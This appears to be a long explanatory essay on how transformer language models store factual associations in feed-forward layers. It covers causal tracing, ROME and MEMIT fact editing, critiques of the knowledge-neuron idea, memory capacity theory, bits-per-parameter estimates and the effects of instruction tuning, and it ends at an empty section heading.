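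Meng and colleagues then restored a hidden state while holding the feed-forward layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs instead made no such difference. This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers are needed to get from the name "Space Needle" to the answer "Seattle". But tracing follows one text's hidden states through the network, and the claim about storage concerns the weights, so the next step was to edit them.

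### Writing a new fact into a layer

Their editing method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it changes the values in one middle layer. Meng and colleagues treat the whole value matrix as the memory, and their "key" for the Space Needle is the full list of memory coefficients that the name produces, which they average over several contexts. Call this list m*. They also search for an output vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at the last token of the name. ROME then changes every value in the layer:

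vᵢ → vᵢ + aᵢΛ, where a = C⁻¹m* and Λ = (v* − current output) / (a · m*)

The vector Λ points from the current output to the desired one, so all the values move along the same line by different amounts. The division makes the name produce exactly v*. The matrix C records which coefficients tend to be large, individually and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The update uses the inverse of C to direct the change toward what is unusual about this subject's coefficients, in order to disturb other facts as little as possible.

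The two-cell layer from earlier shows why this is difficult. Its coefficients were 1 and 0.2, and its output was (2, 0.4), or "Paris". Suppose the desired output is (0.4, 2), or "Rome", and C is the identity matrix. ROME would produce this output by changing the values from (2, 0) and (0, 2) to about (0.46, 1.54) and (−0.31, 2.31). But the input (1, 0), which used to give "Paris", would now give "Rome" as well. A real layer has thousands of cells and can separate subjects better, but an edit can still change the outputs for similar subjects.

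Meng and colleagues measured this with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if neither ranks first. Here are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately:

| Method | New answer beats old | Also in rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep their answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
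| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. Its edits also affected text that the researchers had not optimised for. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it did not start describing Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a doctor. On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

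*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to thousands of facts. Its method, MEMIT, divides each change among several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters). It also fits old and new associations together and accepts small errors, whereas ROME requires an exact output for each new fact. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the original answer was still more probable in 73.7% of cases, compared with 83.5% before editing. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave about 50% on all three measures.

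MEMIT also damages a model when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that such edits to GPT-J increasingly disturbed other facts, although the model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME.

These experiments show that a few feed-forward layers can hold thousands of new associations in a form the rest of the model can use, but they do not show where pretraining stored the original ones.

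### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to move the location from the last token of the landmark's name to the last token of the prompt, where it predicts the next word. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts per model that the model already answered correctly. In this account, early feed-forward layers first add many properties of the Space Needle to the hidden state at the end of its name. Information about the relation, "is in downtown", then reaches the end of the prompt. Finally, attention uses the relation to pick out "Seattle" from those properties.

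For the first step, they applied vocabulary projection to the hidden state at the end of the subject's name. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share was close to 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the name's input vectors. Removing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention cut it by less than 30%. Removing ten layers may also disrupt later processing, so the 88% doesn't measure how much those layers store. But the contrast with attention is hard to explain unless the feed-forward layers supply most of the subject's properties.

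To find out when information reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues blocked its attention to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject's name, which express the relation, reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the name reduced it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in later layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

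In the last step, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top word for 68.2% of facts. The same was true of at least one feed-forward layer for 31.3% of facts. The answers that attention extracted ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention was not simply copying the subject's most prominent property.

However, attention layers also store some facts, or at least duplicate some of what the feed-forward layers store. In 30.2% of these extractions by attention in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) already linked the subject to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) further complicates the sequence by describing recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up.

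### Tracing does not predict where edits work

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers that tracing identifies. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They traced each fact separately, then used ROME to edit it in each of nine layers. They mainly measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

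At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other goals, where success varied more. ROME's high average score, above 96% in every layer except the last, is therefore unlikely to be the only reason tracing made so little difference. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. One of the other goals was to erase the true answer, which comes closest to a direct test of storage because a fact should be easiest to erase where it is stored.

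Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They still consider tracing informative about which hidden states carry a fact, because it had correctly pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

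This defence is reasonable, but if an edit can succeed in layers that did not hold the original fact, its success is no evidence of where the fact was stored. Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts, but Hase and colleagues found no such agreement for individual facts.

### Facts or patterns of words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, raised a different objection. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to the English grammar rule that makes "this student" correct and "this students" incorrect. In BERT, the method found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely.

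The plural cell did not quite follow the grammatical rule. Switching it off also made "scattered" less likely, a word that occurs more often with plural nouns but is also correct in phrases like "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such cells track which words tend to appear together. The effects were also small. Switching off the cells reversed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases.

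Niu and colleagues tested ROME with prompts whose answers should follow from an edited fact. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Another edit changed the answer for who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, but the model still answered with a dentist when the prompt said "tooth pain". ROME changed the original answer in at least 96% of cases in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but it did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues therefore argue that feed-forward layers store patterns of "token expression" and not knowledge.

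The grammar result is compatible with the layers storing facts, since they could hold both facts and grammatical patterns. The small effects are also unsurprising, because the method changes only one or a few cells. ROME, which changes all the values in a layer, almost always changes the answer.

The failure on reversed statements is to be expected from a key-value memory. The name "Canada" retrieves "Ottawa", but "Ottawa" need not retrieve "Canada", just as a phone book sorted by name is little help in finding whose number you have. Meng and colleagues had reported this limit themselves and noted that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

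The "tooth pain" example is harder to explain away. If "toothache" and "tooth pain" had led to the same coefficients in the edited layer, the edit would have worked for both, so the memory still seems to depend on the exact wording at that layer. A defender could reply that the edit is at fault rather than the original memory, because pretraining presents a fact in many wordings and ROME optimises only a few. There is also some evidence that models use the stored facts more widely. Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* that strengthening recall improved performance on reasoning tasks.

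Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues accept that feed-forward weights store complex, interpretable patterns, but they require knowledge to still hold when a fact is reworded with synonyms or reversed. By that standard, these edits do not create knowledge. All their findings are compatible with the weaker claim that the layers store associations from names to properties.

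### Trying to read the lookup cell by cell

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated how the lookup works. They chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and hoped to explain how a model can store such facts in superposition.

One group of researchers reduced the problem of factual recall to a stack of five feed-forward layers from a pretrained language model. The input was the sum of the token vectors for an athlete's name, and the output was a hidden state from which the athlete's sport could be read. The stack gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The researchers then tried to explain how its cells produced these answers and, by their own account, mostly failed, though they ruled out some simple hypotheses and gained some understanding of why the problem is hard.

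A small example shows how a memory can work without having a cell for each fact. Suppose that three cells push toward basketball by 2, −1 and −1, where negative numbers favour baseball:

| Athlete | Active cells | Total | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | First and second | 1 | Basketball |
| Ben | First and third | 1 | Basketball |
| Cal | Second and third | −2 | Baseball |

All three answers are right, but no single cell stores any one athlete's sport. The second cell pushes toward baseball even for Ann, who plays basketball. Turning off the first cell would change the answers for both Ann and Ben. An explanation of this kind becomes very long when there are thousands of cells and athletes, and five layers that feed into each other.

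The failure is a problem for the idea that each cell holds one readable memory, but much less so for the idea that the layers store facts together, which the experiment in some ways supports. A person's name reveals very little about their sport, so a network that can match names to sports must have memorised most of the pairs. The five extracted feed-forward layers recovered most of the answers without using attention, although some of the information could be in the input vectors.

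In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct feed-forward layers that hold chosen facts, but they say it is unclear how trained models store facts.

### Cells that compute

Not everything that a feed-forward layer contributes is a stored association. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, and the model needs the larger one. A cell with the key (1, −1) has the coefficient ReLU(a − b), and

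max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

For a = 5 and b = 3, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. For a = 3 and b = 5, it gives 5 + 0 = 5. The cell has a key and a value like any other, but it doesn't store a list of number pairs and their answers. It works for any two numbers, including pairs that never appeared in training, whereas no such general rule produces "Seattle" from "Space Needle".

Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, studied this kind of computation with an artificial task in which the input determines whether the model should add numbers or find the largest. Attention alone could not do the task, which required a non-linear feed-forward layer. The trained layer had separate groups of cells for the two operations. Disabling one group impaired addition but not finding the maximum, and disabling the other did the reverse. This pattern, which psychologists call a double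 dissociation, is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a single impairment, which could just mean that one task is more fragile.

A layer trained on one artificial task may be more neatly organised than one in a language model, which has to do many things at once. Rahman and colleagues also found sparse activity in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with cells specialised for categories such as nouns and verbs. This fits the grammar results of Niu and colleagues, whose plural cell applied to nouns in general, more like an approximate rule than an entry about one noun. But specialisation for nouns does not show that DistilBERT, like the artificial model, has separate circuits for different operations.

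Tracing is also harder to interpret because a feed-forward layer may be necessary for an answer without storing the fact. It may instead convert the name into a form that a later layer uses to look up the fact. Restoring or removing the layer's output can change the answer in either case, so tracing alone doesn't distinguish between them.

### Which version of the claim survives

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and BERT, which are several years old. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared factual recall across model families. It found that early feed-forward layers played a key role in GPT-type models, consistent with the earlier evidence, but that recall in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, depended more on attention than on the feed-forward layers.

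Attention may be important in Qwen because its weights store the facts, or because it combines the tokens of a name so that later layers can look up facts about it. A larger effect from attention is consistent with both explanations. Until experiments on more current models distinguish between them, results from GPT-2 are weak evidence of where a Qwen model stores its facts.

In GPT-type models, the early and middle feed-forward layers together hold much of the information that connects a name to its properties. Attention then selects the property relevant to the prompt, and its own weights contain some of the same connections. The evidence does not support the idea that each fact has its own cell, or even its own layer. A changed answer also does not show that the old fact is gone. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as Canada's capital, the model could still complete the sentence about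 Ottawa.

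## How many facts can a feed-forward layer hold?

If every fact had its own cell, a layer could hold only as many facts as it has cells. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, describe a theoretical model of this kind. Each word in its vocabulary has a cell whose key is the word's embedding and whose value encodes how likely each word is to come next. Such a memory is easy to read, but with hidden states of 1,024 numbers, each key and its value together take up 2,048 parameters. Facts need far fewer parameters if they share them, as the three athletes shared cells in the example above, but then recalling one fact also brings up parts of others.

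### Many facts in one matrix

The simplest shared memory is a single matrix, W. To store a fact, take the vector k for its subject and the vector v for its answer, and add their outer product, vkᵀ, to W. The outer product is a table containing every number in v multiplied by every number in k. After several facts,

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Wx = (k₁ · x)v₁ + (k₂ · x)v₂ + …

The second line is the sum over cells from the first section, without ReLU. But W stays the same size however many facts go into it.

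Suppose France has the key (1, 0), Italy has the key (0, 1), and the answer vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying W by France's key gives 1 × "Paris" + 0 × "Rome", which is exact recall. If we add Britain, with the answer "London" and a key at 60 degrees to France's, or about (0.5, 0.87), France's key gives "Paris" + 0.5 × "London", because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The unwanted 0.5 × "London" is called interference. Britain's key gives 1 for "London", 0.87 for "Rome" and 0.5 for "Paris". The right capital still scores highest for all three countries, but for Britain, "London" leads "Rome" by only 0.13.

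Interference is worse when facts share an answer. If the matrix stores currencies instead, France and Italy both have "euro" and Britain has "pound". Britain's key then gives 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 for "euro" and 1 for "pound", so the matrix wrongly returns "euro".

There is much more room in high dimensions. Only 1,024 directions can be exactly perpendicular in a space of d = 1,024 dimensions, but two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. If the keys and values are both random, each unrelated fact changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/d, up or down. These changes partly cancel, so N facts produce interference of about (√N)/d. With 10,000 facts that is 0.1, compared with a score of 1 for the right answer. With a million facts it is about 1, as large as the right answer's score. The memory fails well below a million facts, because the strongest of many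 wrong answers gets several times the typical interference.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a d × d matrix can store a number of facts proportional to d², its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the keys and values are random and fixed, and that no two facts have the same answer. Without the last condition, which the currency example breaks, the capacity can be as low as d. The capacity is also only d if the keys are exactly perpendicular, so a matrix can store more than d facts only with some interference between them.

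### What the non-linearity adds

In a layer without ReLU or a gate, K and V would multiply into a single d × d matrix, and cells beyond the first d would add nothing. With a non-linear function, capacity grows with the number of cells. Nichani and colleagues prove that a layer with m cells can store about md facts, again apart from logarithmic factors. Their construction gives the cells random keys and chooses the values so that the output is approximately

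(k₁ · x)ᵖv₁ + (k₂ · x)ᵖv₂ + …

Raising the overlaps to a power p leaves the right key's overlap at 1 and shrinks the others. In the currency example, squaring reduces the score for "euro" to 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which ties with "pound". Cubing reduces it to about 0.77, so "pound" wins.

The same paper shows that attention can store the facts instead. One-layer transformers trained on 1,024 artificial facts kept accuracy near 100% when feed-forward parameters were exchanged for attention parameters, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant words. Capacity therefore doesn't require facts to be in the feed-forward layers, which is consistent with the evidence that attention matters more for recall in Qwen.

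Information theory limits how many facts any design can hold. Picking one of M equally likely answers takes log₂ M bits, so storing N independent facts takes N log₂ M bits. For example, 1,000 facts with 1,024 possible answers per fact take 10,000 bits in total. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as N log M. The bound Nichani and colleagues proved for feed-forward layers is higher by a factor of about the eleventh power of the logarithm. For a million facts, the natural logarithm is about 14 and its eleventh power is over three trillion, so the bound is of little use for layers of realistic size, although the construction does much better in practice.

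### Building a memory by hand

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, closed most of this gap with a gated layer that works in two steps. It first turns each key into a short code, and then expands the code into an output that matches the right answer best. To produce the codes, the researchers choose the gate projection at random and solve a system of linear equations for the up projection. To expand them, they use a random matrix. Random matrices tend to preserve the angles between vectors, so the code can be much shorter than the hidden state and still distinguish the answers. Its length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of answers, and the layer's parameter count is proportional to

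N log M / ρ²

ρ measures how well separated the answer vectors are, and it is close to zero if two of them are hard to tell apart. If ρ doesn't shrink as the number of facts grows, this matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. ρ also predicted how large a layer trained by gradient descent had to be to store a given number of facts (R² above 0.97). The proof works for almost any set of keys, whereas Nichani and colleagues required random ones.

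In this layer, each number in the code has its own group of cells, and all the cells in a group have the same random vector as their value. Reading the values cell by cell with vocabulary projection would turn up no meaningful words, although the layer answers every question correctly. The facts are all in the up projection, so one could give the same subjects new answers by solving for a new up projection and leaving every value as it was. That counts as redirecting by the definition above, but the old facts would be gone, so unchanged values are not enough to show that a layer has kept its old facts.

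Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, put the facts in the values instead. They choose both the gate and the up projection at random and leave out the SiLU function, so that each coefficient is simply (x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ). For each fact, they add the outer product of its answer and its key's coefficients to the value matrix. This is a Hebbian memory, meaning one that stores associations by adding up such products. Its output is close to the formula above with p = 2. For random keys and values, the smallest margin by which a right answer beats a wrong one is at least

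1 − C√(N log N / (md))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the right answer's signal and the rest is interference. The margin stays positive as long as md grows in proportion to N log N, which again matches the theoretical minimum. The vectors in real language models are clustered rather than random, and the cost rises when keys are crowded together, when values are, or when the facts with similar keys also have easily confused answers.

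The two layers can store the same facts in different matrices, so a capacity bound can't show whether a trained layer keeps its facts in its keys or its values. Layers trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer parameters than the design by Dugan and colleagues, and 6 to 10 times fewer than the best version by Garcia and colleagues. The 2026 paper also proves that one can rewrite almost any feed-forward layer as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs. But this result, like the equivalence Irie and colleagues described, holds whatever the layer has learned.

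### Swapping the memory in a small transformer

A layer inside a transformer rarely receives an exact key, because attention mixes in information from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues tested this by placing finished memories in a one-layer transformer, which had to find one key token among junk tokens and give the matching answer. A memory with a barely positive margin stored all its facts, but the transformer could use them reliably only when the margin was larger. Dugan and colleagues found that when they transformed the embeddings to fit more facts into a layer, its output also became more sensitive to small changes in the input, and the transformer retrieved a smaller share of the stored facts.

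Both groups then edited facts by replacing the whole layer. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sentences about books and their authors, with a frozen memory supplying the facts, then swapped in a memory with revised facts without further training the transformer. In the 2025 experiment, the model gave the new facts with over 99% accuracy, and its prediction error on other tokens rose by only about 3%. In 2026, the researchers changed 10% of the facts and used a score that combines success on edited facts, unedited facts and rephrased prompts. Swapping scored 0.999, while the best competing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. The swapped-in memories were trained by gradient descent, but hand-built ones also scored above 0.98.

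This comparison favours swapping, because the new memory is made from a complete list of the facts it should hold, while AlphaEdit has to modify existing weights. Nobody has such a list for a layer in a pretrained model. Dugan and colleagues also had to change the transformer to make it use their memories on the junk-token task. Among other things, they removed the connections that let the hidden state bypass the layer, and fixed two of the attention matrices. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis applies only to constructed layers in a one-layer transformer, and leave pretrained language models to future work.

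### Bits per parameter in trained models

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much trained models store. They invented biographies for up to 20 million people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. Because the choices are random, one can calculate how many bits are needed to record them. A birth date has 67,200 possibilities and takes about 16 bits, and the five attributes together take about 47. They trained models from scratch on these biographies and used the models' accuracy to calculate how many bits the models must contain.

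GPT-2-style models of many sizes stored about two bits per parameter, or one person's attributes in roughly 23 parameters. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Reaching two bits per parameter required training on each fact about 1,000 times, and with 100 exposures capacity fell to one bit. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, so two bits per parameter is an optimistic figure for a model trained on ordinary web text.

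Two bits per parameter is also a figure for the whole model. Models with no feed-forward layers came close to it, so feed-forward parameters don't seem to be especially good at storing facts. These layers may hold many facts mainly because they are large. If the figure did apply to each layer separately, a layer with 8.4 million parameters, as in the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied, could hold the attributes of about 360,000 people. That is nearly 90 people for each of its 4,096 cells, far more than the layer could hold if each cell stored one fact.

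Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) later reached a higher estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained GPT-style models on random strings and measured how many bits each model saved when used to compress them. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so any saving must come from memorisation. As the data grew, the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

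*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats this as a refinement of the earlier estimate and gives a range of two to four bits per parameter, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can memorise a random string without being able to answer questions about it, so the lower figure is a better guide to usable facts. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and its own family of small transformers, and found about 0.78.

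### Layers that see only one token

The constructed memories work best with clean keys, but a real layer's input depends on the surrounding text. *MemoryLLM* removes this dependence by giving every feed-forward layer only the embedding of the current token, while attention works as usual. The feed-forward layers therefore give the same output for "Jordan" whether the text is about the country or the basketball player. After training, one can compute their outputs for the whole vocabulary and replace the layers with a lookup table.

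The researchers trained these models and ordinary ones on the same 50 billion tokens. Here are their perplexities on two collections of text (lower is better):

| Model | Total parameters | C4 | WikiText-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 737 million | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| Feed-forward layers without context | 737 million | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary | 265 million | 23.2 | 32.2 |

At the same total size, removing context raised perplexity by 12% on C4 and 18% on WikiText-2. On both datasets, the model without context improved on the smaller ordinary model by only about a third as much as the larger ordinary model did. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in shape, but it suggests that much of the usefulness of feed-forward layers depends on context.

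However, not all feed-forward parameters need access to the full hidden state. In a variant called Flex-MemoryLLM, about three-eighths of them form a linear layer that reads it, and the rest remain a lookup table. With 1.2 billion total parameters, this variant performed nearly as well as an ordinary model of the same size. The gap between the ordinary and context-free models also narrowed with longer training.

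In another experiment, the researchers halved the output of the feed-forward layers in a context-free model. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 52% to 32%, while accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell only from 70% to 68%. They conclude that these layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. Some of their evidence is weak, because accuracy on Winogrande, one of the reasoning tests that barely changed, had little room to fall. It started at 52%, and guessing gets 50%.

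A lookup table indexed by token also has no entry for "Space Needle", because the name is more than one token. Attention has to combine the tokens before the name can serve as a key to a memory. This fits the tracing results from GPT-2 XL, which pointed to the last token of the name.

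## Does instruction tuning rotate stored knowledge toward user tasks?

Further training can move every value in a layer a little without destroying what the layer holds, as long as the values move together. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that instruction tuning does something like this, leading feed-forward layers to "rotate their pre-trained knowledge toward user-oriented tasks" such as writing and coding. They mainly compare LLaMA, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations people had with ChatGPT. They repeated the comparison with Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version.

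### Naming the main directions of a layer

Because many cells have several unrelated meanings, Wu and colleagues read the main directions of each layer's values instead of the single values. To find these directions, they subtracted the average value from each row of the value matrix and computed

C = ṼᵀṼ

where Ṽ is the matrix after the subtraction. C records which coordinates tend to be large together across the layer's values. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions. The values vary most along the first one, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all those before it.

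Suppose a layer has four cells with the values (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1.9) and (0, −1.9). As before, the first coordinate is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome". The average value is zero, and C has 8 and 7.22 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first principal direction is therefore (1, 0), or "Paris", and the second is (0, 1), or "Rome".

In each of LLaMA's 32 layers, Wu and colleagues kept the first 300 of 4,096 directions and listed the 15 words whose output embeddings had the largest projections onto each. This applies vocabulary projection to a direction instead of a single value. They took the candidate words from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, because LLaMA's own vocabulary contains many word fragments that are hard to interpret.

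ChatGPT then summarised each list in a short phrase, or answered "Cannot Tell" if no phrase covered more than half the words. It could name about 60% of the 300 directions in Vicuna's middle layers, and nearly 92% of the first 30 directions in layers 24 to 28. LLaMA's directions were about as easy to name.

Finally, ChatGPT listed the tasks each concept could be useful for and assigned it a linguistic level: phonology (sounds), morphology (word parts), syntax (grammar) or semantics (meaning). It listed almost every concept as useful for writing, so Wu and colleagues split that task into daily, literary and professional writing, and counted a concept if it fitted any of the three. The task labels are still loose. For example, ChatGPT gave the name "medical abbreviations" to a direction in Vicuna's last layer whose top words included "CBT", "HRV" and "TB", and listed it under both writing and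 translation.

### The size of the shift

Wu and colleagues ran the labelling five times. These are the average percentages of concepts in each category, where one concept can count toward several tasks:

| Category | LLaMA | Vicuna | p-value | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 51.47 | 53.50 | 0.015 | 54.10 | 53.53 | 0.20 |
| Coding | 28.64 | 29.45 | 0.035 | 29.72 | 31.90 | 0.000014 |
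| Math | 5.04 | 5.21 | 0.52 | 4.75 | 5.31 | 0.0051 |
| Translation | 26.27 | 25.30 | 0.041 | 24.07 | 23.33 | 0.24 |
| Phonology | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.067 |
| Morphology | 16.83 | 17.16 | 0.42 | 19.44 | 19.08 | 0.065 |
| Syntax | 7.52 | 7.16 | 0.26 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 0.15 |
| Semantics | 74.66 | 74.70 | 0.94 | 74.91 | 74.51 | 0.42 |

The changes are small. In Vicuna, about six more of a layer's 300 directions relate to writing concepts, and two or three more relate to coding concepts.

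A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference between the two models. By the usual threshold of 0.05, Vicuna gained concepts for writing and coding and lost some for translation. But with eight independent comparisons, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.00625. The increases in coding and math in the Mistral models meet that threshold, but none of the LLaMA results does.

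Coding is the only task whose share of concepts rose in both model families with a p-value below 0.05. Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that concepts for writing, coding and math all become significantly more common after tuning, but neither pair of models shows all three increases. Math hardly changed between LLaMA and Vicuna, and writing fell slightly in Mistral. Wu and colleagues speculate that Mistral was already strong at writing before tuning.

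Even the very low p-value for coding in Mistral shows only that ChatGPT would probably find the difference again in these two models. The five repetitions are five labellings of the same models, so they measure how consistently ChatGPT applies its labels. Showing that instruction tuning generally produces the difference would require tuning several models and comparing the results.

The direction of the changes also varied with depth. Wu and colleagues counted the words in ChatGPT's descriptions and listed those whose frequency changed most in each group of four layers. After LLaMA's tuning, "programming" was among the words that rose most in layers 5 to 8 and 13 to 20, but among those that fell most in layers 9 to 12 and 21 to 32. The small overall gain in coding therefore isn't uniform across the network. Translation concepts declined somewhat more consistently, with "foreign-language"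 among the words that fell most in five of the eight groups. Wu and colleagues infer that the model forgot multilingual knowledge, but a one-point drop in a category that includes medical abbreviations is weak evidence of that.

### Why a change in labels need not be a rotation

Wu and colleagues inferred a rotation from the change in labels, but the labels can change without any direction rotating. They did not measure any angle between the directions of the base and tuned models.

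In the four-cell example, suppose tuning lengthens the two "Rome" values from 1.9 to 2.1. The second diagonal entry of C rises from 7.22 to 8.82, and "Rome" becomes the first principal direction. If we looked only at that direction, "Rome" would seem to have replaced "Paris", although every value still points the same way as before. The same can happen at the cut-off of 300 directions. In Vicuna, those directions account for only 22.49% of the variation among a layer's values. The share rises smoothly as more directions are included, so no natural gap separates the first 300 from the rest.

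The sign of a principal direction is also arbitrary. If (1, 0) is a principal direction, so is (−1, 0), and numerical details determine which one the software returns. The top words along (1, 0) are those with the highest scores for "Paris", and the top words along (−1, 0) are those with the lowest. A base model and its tuned version could therefore share a direction and still produce unrelated word lists. This probably adds noise rather than a bias toward coding, but the p-values don't account for this noise because ChatGPT labelled the same lists each time.

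Each direction's list of top words also depends on the output embeddings. If tuning changed those embeddings, the list could change even if the feed-forward layer stayed the same.

The method still has advantages over reading single cells. It covers the whole value matrix, so nobody has to choose which cells to examine, and it needs no test texts, whose selection could bias the result. Wu and colleagues used the same labeller and candidate words for both models, which should cancel much of ChatGPT's bias toward certain labels. The shares of the linguistic levels hardly changed, so they serve as a rough control. The gain in coding also appeared in a second model family.

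This is reasonable evidence that tuning slightly changes which concepts stand out in the values. Two more controls would strengthen it. Tuning LLaMA for equally long on ordinary text would show whether instructions matter or any further training has the same effect. The other control is to have ChatGPT label random directions, since Geva and colleagues found that people see themes even in the top words of random vectors.

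### What changed in attention

Instruction tuning can also redirect a feed-forward layer by changing its input, and Wu and colleagues found some signs of this. They collected 45 verbs often used in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", and listed the word pairs that each attention head links most strongly. They then looked at the heads where tuning had changed the number of pairs for a verb. In LLaMA's first eight layers, the number rose in 66% of these heads for instruction verbs and 50% for common verbs (p = 0.005), compared with 69% and 53% in Mistral's first eight layers (p = 0.011).

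They also estimated how much each word of a prompt influenced the response. Instruction words had a broader influence on Vicuna's responses than on LLaMA's. Within Vicuna's responses, the influence of these words was greater when the model followed the instruction than when it did not. This fits the idea that tuned models make more use of instructions, which would change what reaches the feed-forward layers. The results do not show whether the same cells then respond differently.

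### A stronger version of the claim

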